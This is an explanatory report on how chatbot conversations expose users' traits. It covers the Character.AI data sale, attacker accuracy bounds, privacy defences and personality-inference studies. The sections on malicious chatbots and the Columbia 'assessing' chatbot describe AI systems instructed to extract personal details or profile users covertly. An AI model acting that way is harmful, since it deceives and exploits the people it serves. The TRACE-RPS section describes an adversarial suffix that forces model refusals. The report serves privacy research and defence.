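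No published study has had anything close to the amount of chat data Character.AI holds. The platform has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on it, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Somebody who typed one message a minute for two hours a day would write 3,600 messages in a month. Much of the text is role-play, and a person playing a character of a different age isn't giving reliable evidence of their own. But people also used the characters as therapists and confidants, and told them about self-harm and eating disorders.

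A buyer would also get labels. The company knows which accounts belong to registered minors, so it must hold some kind of age data, and its location data could roughly indicate where people live. The risk scores are judgements that Character.AI has already made about its users, so a new owner would get them without having to infer anything.

The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated one day before Character.AI chose it. It offered $10 million in cash. The agreement did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections, and did not limit how it could use the data or pass it on. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge refused. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

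Forty-two attorneys general objected to the planned sale of Character.AI users' private chats. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports their complaint that the buyer would have no duty to honour users' requests to delete their data. They also argued that state law forbids the sale and that Character.AI had promised users it would not sell their data. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office was less definite, calling the privacy policy "ambiguous", but it noted in its filing that the chatbot told users who asked whether their conversations were private that nothing would be shared without their explicit permission.

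The court has also ordered an independent review. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Lucy Thompson, a data-privacy specialist, was appointed consumer privacy ombudsman. Thompson advises the judge on how a sale would affect users, and the judge can restrict or block the transfer of their data.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on improved terms. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of it is cash. Disney separately won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. As of 5 December, neither sale was final. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI hoped to close by the end of the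 month.

Character.AI disputes that this is a sale to a data buyer. The company argues that Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the platform running, and that chat histories have to move with it if users are to keep their accounts. This is a fair point, and probably how most users would want a handover to work, but it leaves open what else the new owner might do with the histories. In its announcement, Character.AI describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but mentions no binding limit on reuse.

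The company did make a large concession by leaving the accounts and data of under-18s out of the transfer. How well this works depends on whether Character.AI knows who is under 18. If a fifteen-year-old registered as an adult and no age check caught them, their account would be transferred with those of adults. The attorneys general also wanted to protect chats that people wrote as minors, but the concession may not cover someone who wrote everything at 16 and has since turned 18.

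### A chatbot built to draw out personal details

All of these outsiders depend on text that somebody else collected, but an attacker can also set up a chatbot and collect it directly. Staab and colleagues showed in simulated conversations that a model could steer users towards revealing more. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) later tested this on real people.

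They recruited 600 adults online and kept 502 after removing those who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave careless survey answers. Each participant talked to one of 12 chatbots, assigned at random, which left 40 to 45 people per chatbot. The 12 combined three openly available language models with four sets of instructions:

- The benign chatbot had ordinary instructions and no interest in personal details.
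- The direct chatbot asked for personal details openly.
- The user-benefit chatbot answered the user's request first, then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot also answered first, but responded with sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality before asking.

Participants could talk about whatever they wanted, and thought they were testing what the chatbot was like to use. The researchers told them the real purpose afterwards and let them withdraw. Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories.

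More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data, and more than 80% answered every request. The researchers also tried an ordinary web form that offered a more personal chat in return for details. 24% of people gave any details, and 6% filled in everything. However, the form came before the chat started, when people had nothing to gain from it yet. A form placed halfway through a useful conversation might have drawn more answers.

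The direct and user-benefit chatbots extracted the most personal information, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot extracted less than either, but far more than the benign one, most of whose users revealed almost nothing. Age, hobbies and country were the most common disclosures, followed by gender, nationality and job title. People mentioned health conditions and income less often.

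The amount of information a chatbot collects isn't all that matters to an attacker, because users sometimes give false details. Users of the direct and user-benefit chatbots were more likely to say afterwards that they had done so, and they rated those chatbots as riskier. The researchers checked answers against the recruitment site's records and confirmed that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had used one of these two types and 4 the reciprocal type. Part of that gap arises because people who disclosed more gave the researchers more to check. Users trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one.

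Zhan and colleagues conclude that the social approach was the most effective, which is right if the attacker wants to avoid suspicion. The results don't show whether it also yields the most true facts, because the reciprocal chatbot obtained fewer details but a larger share of them were probably true.

The participants were paid volunteers in a university study and knew that researchers might read their words. Some may have been more open than they would be with an unknown app, and others more guarded. They also talked only once, and briefly. Someone who used such a chatbot daily for months could reveal much more, or get tired of the questions and stop using it.

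These chatbots mostly obtained facts that users stated themselves, but such disclosures can still support inference. An operator who asks thousands of people their age could use the answers, some of which would be false, to train a classifier that guesses the age of those who refused to answer. The operator could also skip training and have a language model guess from the whole conversation, as researchers did in the personality experiment where a chatbot encouraged users to talk about themselves.

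This attack requires few resources. Two of the three models in the experiment were small enough to run without a server, and the malicious versions differed from the benign one only in their written instructions. Larger models seemed to extract more information without making users noticeably more suspicious. The operator's main difficulty is attracting users, because a new chatbot starts with none, but platforms that host third-party chatbots can supply an audience.

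### What a website can learn from a user's agent

People increasingly send AI agents to search and read the web for them. An agent often has a lot of information about its user from earlier conversations, and that information affects which pages it opens. If the invented user asked for exercises for a bad back, the agent might skip a page for office workers and open one for people who lift patients. The website's operator can see which page the agent opened, even if the agent never mentions nursing.

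In November 2026, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) showed that a website set up for this purpose could combine many such choices into a profile of the user. In tests of four agents with three underlying language models, the profiles matched the users' true attributes, interests and preferences with an F1 of 0.80. The website received none of the users' words. Four existing defences for agents made almost no difference, since most of them check for private text leaving the agent or for instructions it shouldn't follow.

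The users in this test were 26 personas from a public benchmark. Each persona is a short list of facts, and its conversations are written so that those facts affect the right answer. Many facts about a real person have nothing to do with a given search, and an agent's choices can't reveal a fact that didn't influence them, so a website would probably recover a smaller share of a real person's profile. The score measures how much of a mixed list of facts the attacker recovered, so it can't be compared with Zaman and Garimella's F1 for gender.

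The attacker also has to get the agent to visit its site, and it learns only about the tasks that bring the agent there. Liang and colleagues propose a defence in which the agent fetches a set of pages that doesn't depend on the user, then chooses among them privately. This cut the profile score to 0.39.

### Who holds more than academic researchers

A chatbot provider holds far more text and labels than researchers who rely on volunteers' histories, and a buyer of the whole platform would hold nearly as much. The company behind a popular browser extension can also hold more text than researchers and follow people across several chatbots, but it may know little about who they are.

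Stolen datasets vary the most. One may cover more users than any academic dataset but contain only a dozen messages for the typical user. It has few trait labels unless account records were stolen too, though zero-shot inference doesn't need labels.

A chatbot operator usually starts with less data than researchers in every respect, though it can ask for what it lacks. Advertisers and websites have less conversation text than researchers, and often none. Some know the traits of millions of customers, but they can't learn which words go with which traits without those customers' conversations.

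Researchers have one advantage over everyone in the table because their volunteers fill in personality questionnaires. A provider with a billion users has no Big Five scores for them unless it asks. But it could collect scores from 100,000 users by offering each a free month's subscription for answering 50 questions, and no university could easily match that.

| Party | Text per target | Labelled users | Targets | Legal constraint |
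|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researcher, for comparison | Often a whole history | Hundreds to about a thousand, with questionnaire answers | Volunteers | Consent and ethics review |
| Provider | Whole history on its own service | Potentially millions, from stated ages and remarks in chats | All its users | Privacy law and its own published policies |
| Advertiser | None from the provider; only what people do on its own site | Its customers, but without their conversations | People who click and then give their details | Privacy law and the platform's advertising rules |
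| Data buyer | Whole histories if it buys a platform | Potentially millions, if ages or locations come with the chats | Every account transferred | Privacy and consumer law; in a bankruptcy, any conditions the court sets |
| Thief | From a few messages to a whole history | Few, unless account records are stolen too | Up to tens of millions in one breach | Criminal law, which the thief is already breaking |
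| Chatbot operator | Usually one or a few conversations, which it can steer | Users who answer its questions, some of them falsely | Whoever it can attract | Privacy and consumer law, and the rules of any hosting platform |
| Website visited by an agent | None; only the agent's choices of page | Usually none, and it may not need them | Users whose agents reach the site | Privacy law, which is hard to enforce when no private text visibly changes hands |

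## What a measured accuracy proves about a stronger attacker

Suppose researchers sort 700 chatbot users into low, middle and high extraversion, guess each user's group from their conversations, and are right 60% of the time. This result supports the conclusion that, under certain conditions, the chatbot's provider could do at least as well. The provider has far more text and far more users, but the 60% figure isn't enough to work out how much better it could do, if at all.

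### The lower-bound argument

Let $X$ be everything the attacker sees of a user, $Y$ the user's true trait, and $f$ the rule that turns $X$ into a guess. The attacker's accuracy is the probability that the guess is right:

$$A(f) = P(f(X) = Y)$$

The best possible attacker uses the most accurate of all available rules. These include the researchers' rule, so this attacker does at least as well as the researchers.

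Now give another attacker some extra information $Z$, such as two more years of messages or a billing address. Every rule that uses only $X$ is still available, since the attacker can look at $X$ and ignore $Z$. So

$$\max_g P(g(X,Z) = Y) \;\ge\; \max_f P(f(X) = Y) \;\ge\; A(f)$$

The same reasoning applies to other advantages. An attacker with a million labelled users can ignore all but 700, and one with a huge data centre can leave most of it idle. The accuracy one attacker has reached is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker with at least the same data can achieve.

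Real attackers sometimes fail to benefit from extra access. Jayaraman and Evans gave one attacker 5,000 of the Texas records and let it query a model trained on the targets' records. It got 60 of its 100 picks right, two fewer than gap-filling alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but the extra access brought no apparent improvement. Such an attacker can always use the simpler method instead, and a published paper usually describes its method well enough to copy.

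An attacker with "at least the same data" must also have the labels. A provider without Big Five scores for its own users can't retrain the researchers' personality classifier, though it could obtain the finished one from them. It could also use zero-shot inference, which needs no labelled training data.

### When the floor carries over

The 60% is a lower bound on the provider's accuracy only if the researchers measured it fairly and the provider is guessing the same trait, for the same kind of people, from comparable text.

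A fair measurement here is an unbiased one, meaning that if researchers repeated the test on many different groups of volunteers, the scores would average out to the true accuracy. Romanelli and Palamidessi (2020) point out in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* that a trained classifier's score on fresh test cases is unbiased in this sense. The score is no longer unbiased if researchers try twenty classifiers on the same test users and report the best result. Even an unbiased score can be too high by luck in a single study, so the minimum accuracy a study proves is always somewhat below the accuracy it reports.

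The population matters because attackers are often better at recognising some groups than others. An attacker that correctly identifies 90% of men and 50% of women would be about 77% accurate in a sample that is two-thirds men, but only 70% accurate among users who are half men and half women. A provider whose users are evenly split would therefore be wrong to treat 77% as a floor, although it could correct the figure if the researchers had reported results for men and women separately.

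The same trait can also be defined in different ways. A study may call the top third of its volunteers "high" in extraversion, while an advertiser wants to find the top tenth. Predicting age can mean choosing among five brackets or deciding whether someone is under 18. Accuracy measured under one definition does not establish a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve under another.

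Finally, the new attacker needs text at least as revealing as the researchers had. Volunteers who donate a full ChatGPT export may provide years of messages. The exposed database of Chat & Ask AI held about a dozen messages per user on average, so a thief with data on 25 million users could infer traits much less accurately than researchers with data on 700. A provider, by contrast, has everything its users exported and perhaps also some chats that they deleted before donating.

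### Bayes error

A floor leaves open how far accuracy could rise. The limit is set by the Bayes error, the smallest error any attacker could make from the given data. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, define it for a guess that is simply right or wrong. In the notation used here, their definition is

$$R^* = 1 - \sum_x \max_y P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

For each observation $x$ the attacker might make, the best rule is to guess the trait value $y$ that occurs with $x$ most often. The Bayes error is the rate at which those guesses are wrong.

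Suppose an attacker wants to know which of 100 users are parents, and can see only whether each has asked about a school timetable. Forty have, and 30 of them are parents. Of the 60 who haven't, 12 are parents. The best rule is to guess "parent" for the 40 and "not a parent" for the 60. This rule is wrong about 10 people in the first group and 12 in the second, so the Bayes error is 22%. An attacker who saw nothing would guess "not a parent" for everyone and be wrong about 42.

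A better algorithm couldn't reduce the 22% error rate, because its input is the same for all 40 people who asked about timetables. More labelled users would help an attacker who didn't yet know that most people who ask about timetables are parents, but they wouldn't help one who already knows the best guess for each group.

More text about each target can reduce the Bayes error. Suppose the attacker can also see who has asked about packed lunches. Ten of the 60 have, and nine of those ten are parents. The attacker now guesses "parent" for these ten and is wrong about one of them, three of the other 50, and the same 10 people outside the 60 as before. The Bayes error falls from 22% to 14%.

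Extra text can't raise the Bayes error, since an attacker can ignore it, but it doesn't always lower it. If half of the 40 had also asked about car insurance, and 15 of the 20 in each half were parents, the attacker would make the same guesses as before.

### Few labelled users or a limited model

A real attacker usually makes more errors than the Bayes error requires. Let $R(f)$ be the error of a trained classifier, and $R(f_M)$ the error that the same kind of model would make if it had learned from unlimited labelled users. Then

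$$R(f) - R^* = \underbrace{R(f) - R(f_M)}_{\text{too few labelled users}} + \underbrace{R(f_M) - R^*}_{\text{limited model}}$$

In the extraversion study, $R(f)$ is 40%. Suppose that the same kind of classifier would reach 33% if trained on unlimited labelled users, and that the Bayes error is 25%. Then, of the 15-point excess over the Bayes error, 7 points come from having too few labelled users and 8 come from the limits of that kind of classifier.

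Training on more labelled users can remove the 7 points but not the 8. For instance, a classifier that only counts words can't tell "the son of my teacher" from "the teacher of my son", however many parents it learns from. A model that uses word order can, so it may remove some of the 8 points.

The two parts also affect each other. A richer model has more to learn, and with a few hundred labelled users it may fit so many chance patterns in the sample that its total error rises. Researchers with small samples therefore have good reason to use simple classifiers. A provider with millions of labelled users could use a richer model and might reduce both parts at once. Zero-shot inference improves only with a better model or better instructions.

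But the researchers observe only the 40%. The other two numbers in this example are invented, and the study gives no way to find the real values. Romanelli and Palamidessi note that the gap between a trained model and the best possible one is never negative, but that calculating it requires the true distribution of the data, which nobody has. The best attacker with the same text would beat the researchers by one point if the Bayes error were 39%, and by 30 points if it were 10%.

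### A ceiling from nearest neighbours

Researchers can sometimes estimate a limit on the accuracy of any classifier. *Bayes, not Naïve* (Cherubin, 2017) did this for website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper guesses which page someone is visiting from the size and timing of their encrypted traffic. For more than a decade, researchers had tested defences against the best attacks of the day, but newer attacks kept breaking those defences. Cherubin used a 1967 result by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart to estimate a limit that would hold whatever classifier an attacker used.

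Their result is about a simple method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the labelled user whose text is most similar to the target's and guesses that the target shares that user's trait. With unlimited labelled users, it would always find someone who writes almost exactly as the target does. Suppose that 80% of people who write this way are parents. The best attacker guesses "parent" and is wrong 20% of the time. The nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong whenever one of the target and the neighbour is a parent and the other isn't. This happens with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, which is less than twice the best attacker's error rate.

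Cover and Hart proved that something similar holds in general. For a trait with $L$ possible values, as the number of labelled users grows without limit,

$$R^* \;\le\; R^{NN} \;\le\; R^*\left(2 - \frac{L}{L-1}R^*\right)$$

where $R^{NN}$ is the nearest-neighbour error. To turn this into a limit on the best attacker, write $c$ for $L/(L-1)$. Multiplying the right-hand inequality by $c$ and rearranging gives $(1 - cR^*)^2 \le 1 - cR^{NN}$, and taking square roots gives

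$$R^* \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - c\,R^{NN}}\right)$$

With three extraversion groups and a nearest-neighbour error of 0.45, $c$ is 1.5 and 1 − 1.5 × 0.45 is 0.325, whose square root is about 0.570. The Bayes error is therefore at least two-thirds of 1 − 0.570, or about 0.287, so no attacker could exceed an accuracy of about 71%. The nearest-neighbour classifier is right 55% of the time, so the best possible accuracy is between 55% and about 71%.

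That would be very useful to know about a provider, but the calculation is valid only if 0.45 is the error with unlimited labelled users. With a few hundred, the most similar user may not be very similar, and the nearest-neighbour error is usually higher than it would be with unlimited users. Suppose that it is 0.45 with 600 labelled users but would settle at 0.36 with millions. The same formula then gives a Bayes error of at least 0.215 and a maximum accuracy of about 79%, so a provider could exceed the 71% ceiling that the researchers had announced.

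The limit also applies only to the features the researchers chose, meaning the numbers they turned the text into. Cherubin gives an example from website fingerprinting, where one defence loads a random second page in the background to confuse the eavesdropper. In a test with 100 pages, the method put the smallest possible error at 77.8% with the features of a 2006 attack, but at 42.6% with those of a 2014 attack. The defence and the recorded traffic were the same, but the later features preserved more of what distinguished one page from another.

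In principle, researchers could avoid this by working from the raw data. Turning data into features can only lose information, so no choice of features can have a lower Bayes error than the raw data. But when Cherubin tried this on 9,000 recorded page visits, the raw data gave higher limits than the best features, because the nearest-neighbour method learned too slowly from such complicated records. Raw chatbot histories vary far more than the traffic from 100 web pages, so a few hundred of them would be even less adequate.

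### Why a finite sample cannot settle the ceiling

A better estimator might need fewer users, but none can guarantee a good estimate from a limited number. Cherubin and colleagues trace this to David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem. Under the theorem, every learning method, including random guessing, does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when its results are averaged over all possible distributions of the data, with each given equal weight. So for any method of estimating the Bayes error, there is some distribution on which another method would need less data.

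An artificial case shows how badly an estimate can go wrong. It had 10,000 possible observations and two possible secrets. Each observation fully determined the secret, so the Bayes error was zero, but neighbouring observations always belonged to opposite secrets. A nearest-neighbour method that takes a vote among several neighbours did worse than random guessing over a range of sample sizes, and it needed about 62,000 examples before its error came close to zero. Researchers who had stopped earlier might have concluded that the secret was safe.

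The nearest-neighbour method did very well in easier cases. In one of them it converged after 333 examples, while simply counting how often each observation went with each secret took 35,016. On real location data that the researchers had blurred with random noise, neither method converged, and only the voting version did. Cherubin and colleagues could tell which estimates had converged because they could calculate the true Bayes error in these tests, which nobody can do for conversations and personality.

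The theorem is less discouraging in practice because people's writing isn't an arbitrary distribution. People who write about similar things tend to have similar lives, and a method that relies on this will usually beat one that doesn't. Romanelli and Palamidessi make the general point that knowledge of a particular problem can get around the theorem, and that neural networks do best on most of the data people care about. Researchers can also measure how accuracy changes as they add users, then extrapolate to estimate what a provider could do. This estimate may be sensible, but it depends on the curve continuing as expected.

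Proving a floor on achievable accuracy requires no such assumption, because one working attacker is enough. A ceiling is harder to prove because it must hold for every possible rule. A modest study can therefore show that 60% accuracy is achievable, but not whether the limit is 61% or 90%, or whether a provider would gain any accuracy from having data on millions of users.

Low scores reveal even less about how accurate an attack could be. Jayaraman and Evans tested two attacks that guessed people's race correctly only 6% of the time in a set of census records. Always guessing the most common race would have been right 78% of the time. Someone who saw only the 6% might have thought race was very well protected.

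### Guesses that population statistics already allow

The 78% raises an objection to the whole exercise, called the imputation critique after the statistical practice of filling in missing values. If an attacker can guess a trait from population statistics alone, a correct guess doesn't show that the conversation leaked anything. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis, 2025) illustrates this with a dataset of professions. An attacker who guesses that every construction worker in it is a man may be right 98% of the time, but anyone could have made the same guess without the dataset.

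*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude could guess the traits of 1,000 Twitter/X users from the text of 10,000 of their posts. The users had stated their traits in a survey. Claude was right about race 79% of the time, but 79% of the users were white, so always guessing "white" would have done as well. For gender, it did better than always guessing the most common value (69% against 54%), and for political ideology it did slightly better (35% against 31%). For the other six traits, it did no better than that baseline, or did worse. The posts averaged only 92 characters, so these results are a poor guide to what a long chatbot history would reveal.

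The natural reply to the critique is to report the gain over the baseline. Romanelli and Palamidessi define leakage as the difference or ratio between the attacker's success after seeing the data and its success before. For gender in the Twitter/X test, the difference is 15 points and the ratio is about 1.28. For race, the difference is zero and the ratio is 1.

A gain of zero in accuracy doesn't prove that the posts contain no information about race. Claude identified 96% of white users correctly, so it labelled at most 4% of them black, but it labelled 17% of black users black. These two rates would be about the same if the posts contained no information about race. Overall accuracy didn't change because the extra correct guesses about black and Hispanic users roughly balanced the extra errors about white users.

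It is harder to decide what information the baseline should use. Suppose an attacker guesses that the invented user with the visa form, who lifts patients at work, is a woman. The conversation makes this guess more accurate than a baseline that uses no information about the user, but barely more accurate than one that uses the user's job. An employer already knows the job, so its guess should be compared with the baseline that uses it, while the guess of a stranger who learned the job from the chat should be compared with the baseline that doesn't.

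Jayaraman and Evans quote the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who makes a similar point that if population patterns let someone guess more accurately about a person, that is a privacy risk, whether or not the person's own data helped to reveal the patterns. They also found that the attacker's gain depends strongly on how much data it already has. Out of 100 picks, an attack that could inspect the inside of a trained model got 26 more right than gap-filling when the attacker had 50 records to learn from, but only two more when it had 5,000.

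A weak baseline makes an attack look more dangerous than it is. Francis discusses a 2014 study of an attack on a model that predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attack's precision was 22% better than guessing from the overall distribution of the trait, but only 3% better than its own precision on people whose data the model had never seen.

This creates a problem for the lower-bound argument. When the baseline attacker knows nothing about individual users, its best strategy is to guess the most common value, and its accuracy is easy to calculate. When it knows each user's job and country, researchers have to train a model to estimate its accuracy. That model's score is itself only a lower bound, because a better model might predict more accurately from the same facts. The measured gain is then the difference between two lower bounds, which can be larger or smaller than the true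 gain. Francis addresses this by making the baseline as strong as possible, training it on the original data for everyone except the target and allowing any prediction method.

Francis also argues that average accuracy can hide serious risks to a few people. In one analysis of the 2010 US census, an attack could name people's race or ethnicity with 95% precision, but for only 0.3% of the population. That is still close to a million people, but too few to change an average over everyone by much. In Francis's own tests, more than a quarter of the attacks were safe by the older measure but risky by one that accounts for such cases. So when a study reports one accuracy for all its users, that figure may be a valid lower bound for an attacker who guesses about everyone, but an attacker who guesses only when confident could be much more accurate.

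### What a test of a defence shows

Researchers who develop defences usually show that their defence lowers an attacker's accuracy. For the same reason as before, that drop doesn't limit what a stronger attacker could do. TRACE-RPS, the defence that Yan and colleagues proposed in 2026, shows why. Its two parts protect users in very different ways.

TRACE rewrites a user's text before they post it. A language model identifies the words that reveal a trait and replaces them with vaguer ones, so that a "bloke in Montreal" becomes "a person in a city". RPS leaves the text unchanged but adds a string of characters at the end to make the attacker's language model refuse to answer. A program finds this string by trying random changes up to 10,000 times and keeping those that make the model more likely to begin its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

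Yan and colleagues tested the combination on two sets of artificial online comments, and it cut the accuracy of four openly available models from roughly 40–57% to below 5%. On one set, the smaller Llama 2 model's accuracy fell from 54% to 0.2%.

An accuracy of 0.2% is far worse than random guessing, which shows that the score mostly reflects refusals. An attacker whose model refuses can still guess at random. When the researchers counted refusals as random guesses, the attackers' success rose to between 13% and 16%. Always guessing the most common value would do at least as well.

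RPS used alone has a more basic weakness. Since it only adds characters, an attacker who deletes them recovers the original text. The best attacker can therefore still reach at least 54% accuracy on that set of comments, however much the added string lowers Llama 2's accuracy. Yan and colleagues tried two ways to remove the string. Cutting between 8 and 64 characters from the end brought Llama 2 back up to 27.4%, but barely helped a newer Llama model. Having GPT-4o remove anything that looked odd brought the newer model up to 33.9%. Neither method recovered the full original accuracy, but both were crude, and a motivated attacker could keep trying.

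TRACE does remove information, so it can raise the Bayes error and protect users even from the best attacker, but it is hard to know by how much. On one set of rewritten comments, a small DeepSeek model was right 25% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%. A researcher who had tested only the small model would have badly underestimated the remaining risk. Even Gemini's 42% is only a lower bound on the best attacker's accuracy, and the comments may stay online for years while attackers' models improve.

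Another defence was tested with a better baseline but against only one attacker. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi, 2026) describes a system in which a small model on the user's device adjusts the answers of a large model in the cloud, so that the provider never sees the user's profile. In each of 200 examples, the attacker, a GPT model, received the user's question and the adjusted answer, and chose among five possible values of a trait such as occupation or religion. It was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 55% when the answer had not been adjusted to the profile.

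The defence therefore seems to leak very little, but the 3.5-point difference amounts to seven examples, and a stronger attacker might find more in the adjusted answers. The 55% result is more solid. Even without the profile, the attacker chose correctly that often from one question and an ordinary answer, while random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

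## Studies that predict personality from real conversations

The extraversion study in the examples above is fictional, but it closely resembles a real one. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich trained classifiers to guess the personalities of 668 ChatGPT users from their chat histories. Other researchers have inferred personality from short conversations with specially instructed chatbots and from interviews conducted by a human. The results range from barely better than chance to moderately accurate. Much of the difference comes from who steers the conversation, but the studies also differ in whether the attacker learns from labelled users and in how the researchers score the guesses.

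### What ordinary chats reveal

Cögendez and colleagues collected 62,090 chats from volunteers in the United States and Britain, an average of 93 per person. The volunteers also took a standard personality test, and the researchers divided each of the Big Five traits into three levels. They then fine-tuned an existing language model, RoBERTa-base, by training it further on labelled examples to predict these levels. RoBERTa-base dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, with about 125 million parameters, and it can process at most a few hundred words at a time.

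The chats provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. A typical user's 93 chats all have the same personality scores, so the classifiers had 62,090 texts but only 668 people to learn from. They had even fewer people for any single topic, such as religion or relationships, because not every user discusses it with ChatGPT.

The researchers also sorted the personal information people shared into twenty categories, ranging from jobs and lifestyle to criminal records and sexual orientation. Zaman and Garimella later applied the same categories to their own volunteers' messages and found that about 12% of those containing personal information concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood. Some people evidently describe their character to a chatbot outright, and a classifier can use those descriptions as well as subtler cues.

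According to the abstract, the ETH classifiers beat random guessing "in multiple cases", which implies that they didn't in others. Desmarais gives 61% as the highest accuracy. The abstract's main example is the 44% relative gain for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection. It doesn't state the accuracy behind that gain, but the other figures narrow the range.

With three levels, the baseline is at least one third, so the accuracy must be at least 48%, as in the earlier example. It can be at most 61%, the study's maximum, which would imply a baseline of about 42%. The classifier therefore gained between 15 and 19 percentage points over the baseline on extraversion. That is a substantial improvement, but the classifier still misjudged at least 39% of cases.

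Two news reports differ on which traits were easiest to predict. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism, so the reports differ only on agreeableness and extraversion. Desmarais may be ranking traits by accuracy and RBC-Ukraine by gain over the baseline. For example, if 55% of the volunteers had been in one group for agreeableness, an accuracy of 61% would be a relative gain of only 11%. Extraversion could then have a lower accuracy but a much larger gain.

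According to Desmarais, the classifiers did poorly on conscientiousness. RBC-Ukraine reports that conscientiousness was easier to infer from conversations about religion. These reports are consistent, since a trait can be hard to predict overall but easier to predict within one topic. But a result for one trait in one topic is based on fewer people, and if researchers test many such combinations, the best results will usually be partly due to chance.

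The classifiers also did better with longer histories. This suggests an advantage for a provider, which can read everything a user has typed, but heavy users may also differ from light users in ways that make them easier to classify. Researchers can separate the effect of text length from differences between users by cutting the same person's text to different lengths.

According to the abstract, someone who knows a person's personality could use that knowledge to influence their behaviour, for instance through personalised messages. The news reports mention propaganda campaigns and misuse by companies or governments. Desmarais writes that the researchers consider the risk quite small for any one person but major at large scale. OpenAI already has the chats, but a propagandist would first have to obtain them by one of the routes described earlier.

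The ETH results come close to establishing a lower bound on how accurately OpenAI could predict its users' personalities. The text comes from ordinary ChatGPT use, and OpenAI could copy the method if it collected personality scores from a few hundred users. The researchers used a 2019 model and 668 labelled users, so higher accuracy is probably possible.

In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attachment style, which describes how secure or anxious people feel in close relationships. They warn that people may reveal theirs through the way they converse with ChatGPT, even when they only want help with homework. This is plausible, but an average difference between anxious and secure users doesn't establish that an attacker can tell which group one user belongs to, because most people in both groups may still write in much the same way.

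### When the chatbot asks about the user

An experiment at Columbia University varied the chatbot's behaviour while keeping everything else the same. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, the researchers recruited 600 Americans in February 2024 and kept 566. Each person exchanged 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4, without knowing what the study was about. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three versions:

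- The assessing chatbot had instructions to get to know the user and rate their Big Five traits without letting them notice.
- The acquaintance chatbot had instructions to get a sense of the user's character, as if the two had just met.
- The assistant had only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

They also told half the users to talk as they would with someone they had just met, and the other half to use the chatbot as they would normally use ChatGPT. Afterwards, everyone answered a personality questionnaire with 60 statements. GPT-4 rated each user's traits zero-shot from the transcript three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

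The average correlations between GPT-4's ratings and the users' own scores, across all five traits, were:

| Chatbot | Users told to converse | Users told to use it normally | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing | 0.438 | 0.448 | 0.443 |
| Acquaintance | 0.248 | 0.188 | 0.218 |
| Assistant | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.117 |

The instructions to the chatbot made a large difference, while the instructions to the user made almost none. Squaring the average correlations shows that 0.443 accounts for about 20% of the variation in personality scores and 0.117 for just over 1%. Users were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the gap can't be due to more revealing people choosing the more inquisitive one.

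The closest match to everyday ChatGPT use is the group told to use the assistant normally. In this group, the correlations were 0.19 for neuroticism, 0.18 for agreeableness, 0.09 for extraversion, 0.06 for conscientiousness and 0.02 for openness. The two highest correlations are for the traits that Desmarais says the ETH classifiers predicted best, and the result for conscientiousness is weak in both studies. But the group had only about 90 people, so this agreement could easily be a coincidence.

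Being assessed didn't seem to bother people. They rated the assessing version of the chatbot about as natural, pleasant and engaging as the acquaintance version, and more natural than the assistant version. Users therefore can't count on noticing when a chatbot is collecting information for a personality profile. The operator doesn't need a special model to do this, since the three versions differed only in a few lines of instructions.

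GPT-4 was also about equally accurate for men and women, for younger and older people, and for white and non-white users. The researchers found two significant differences in 25 such comparisons. GPT-4 judged conscientiousness and agreeableness less accurately in people who earned more than $50,000 a year. One or two significant differences would be expected by chance, and the researchers call this part of the analysis preliminary.

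They describe their results as "a lower bound of inference performance" because they used very simple instructions, and better ones or fine-tuning could produce more accurate guesses. This is the lower-bound argument again, but the bound depends on the attacker. It is 0.443 for an operator who can make the chatbot ask questions and 0.117 for a thief with stolen transcripts of ordinary requests.

Real use might give a figure higher than that 0.117, even for ordinary requests. The participants had no real need for a chatbot that day and sent only 15 messages. Someone who asks for advice about an actual quarrel with their sister will probably reveal more, and the ETH volunteers had an average of 93 chats to do it in.

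In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated people's personalities from their Facebook status updates, again without labelled users, and reached an average correlation of 0.29. That is higher than GPT-4 achieved with the acquaintance's transcripts but well below what it achieved with the assessing chatbot's. A few minutes of pointed questions can apparently reveal more about personality than posts written for friends.

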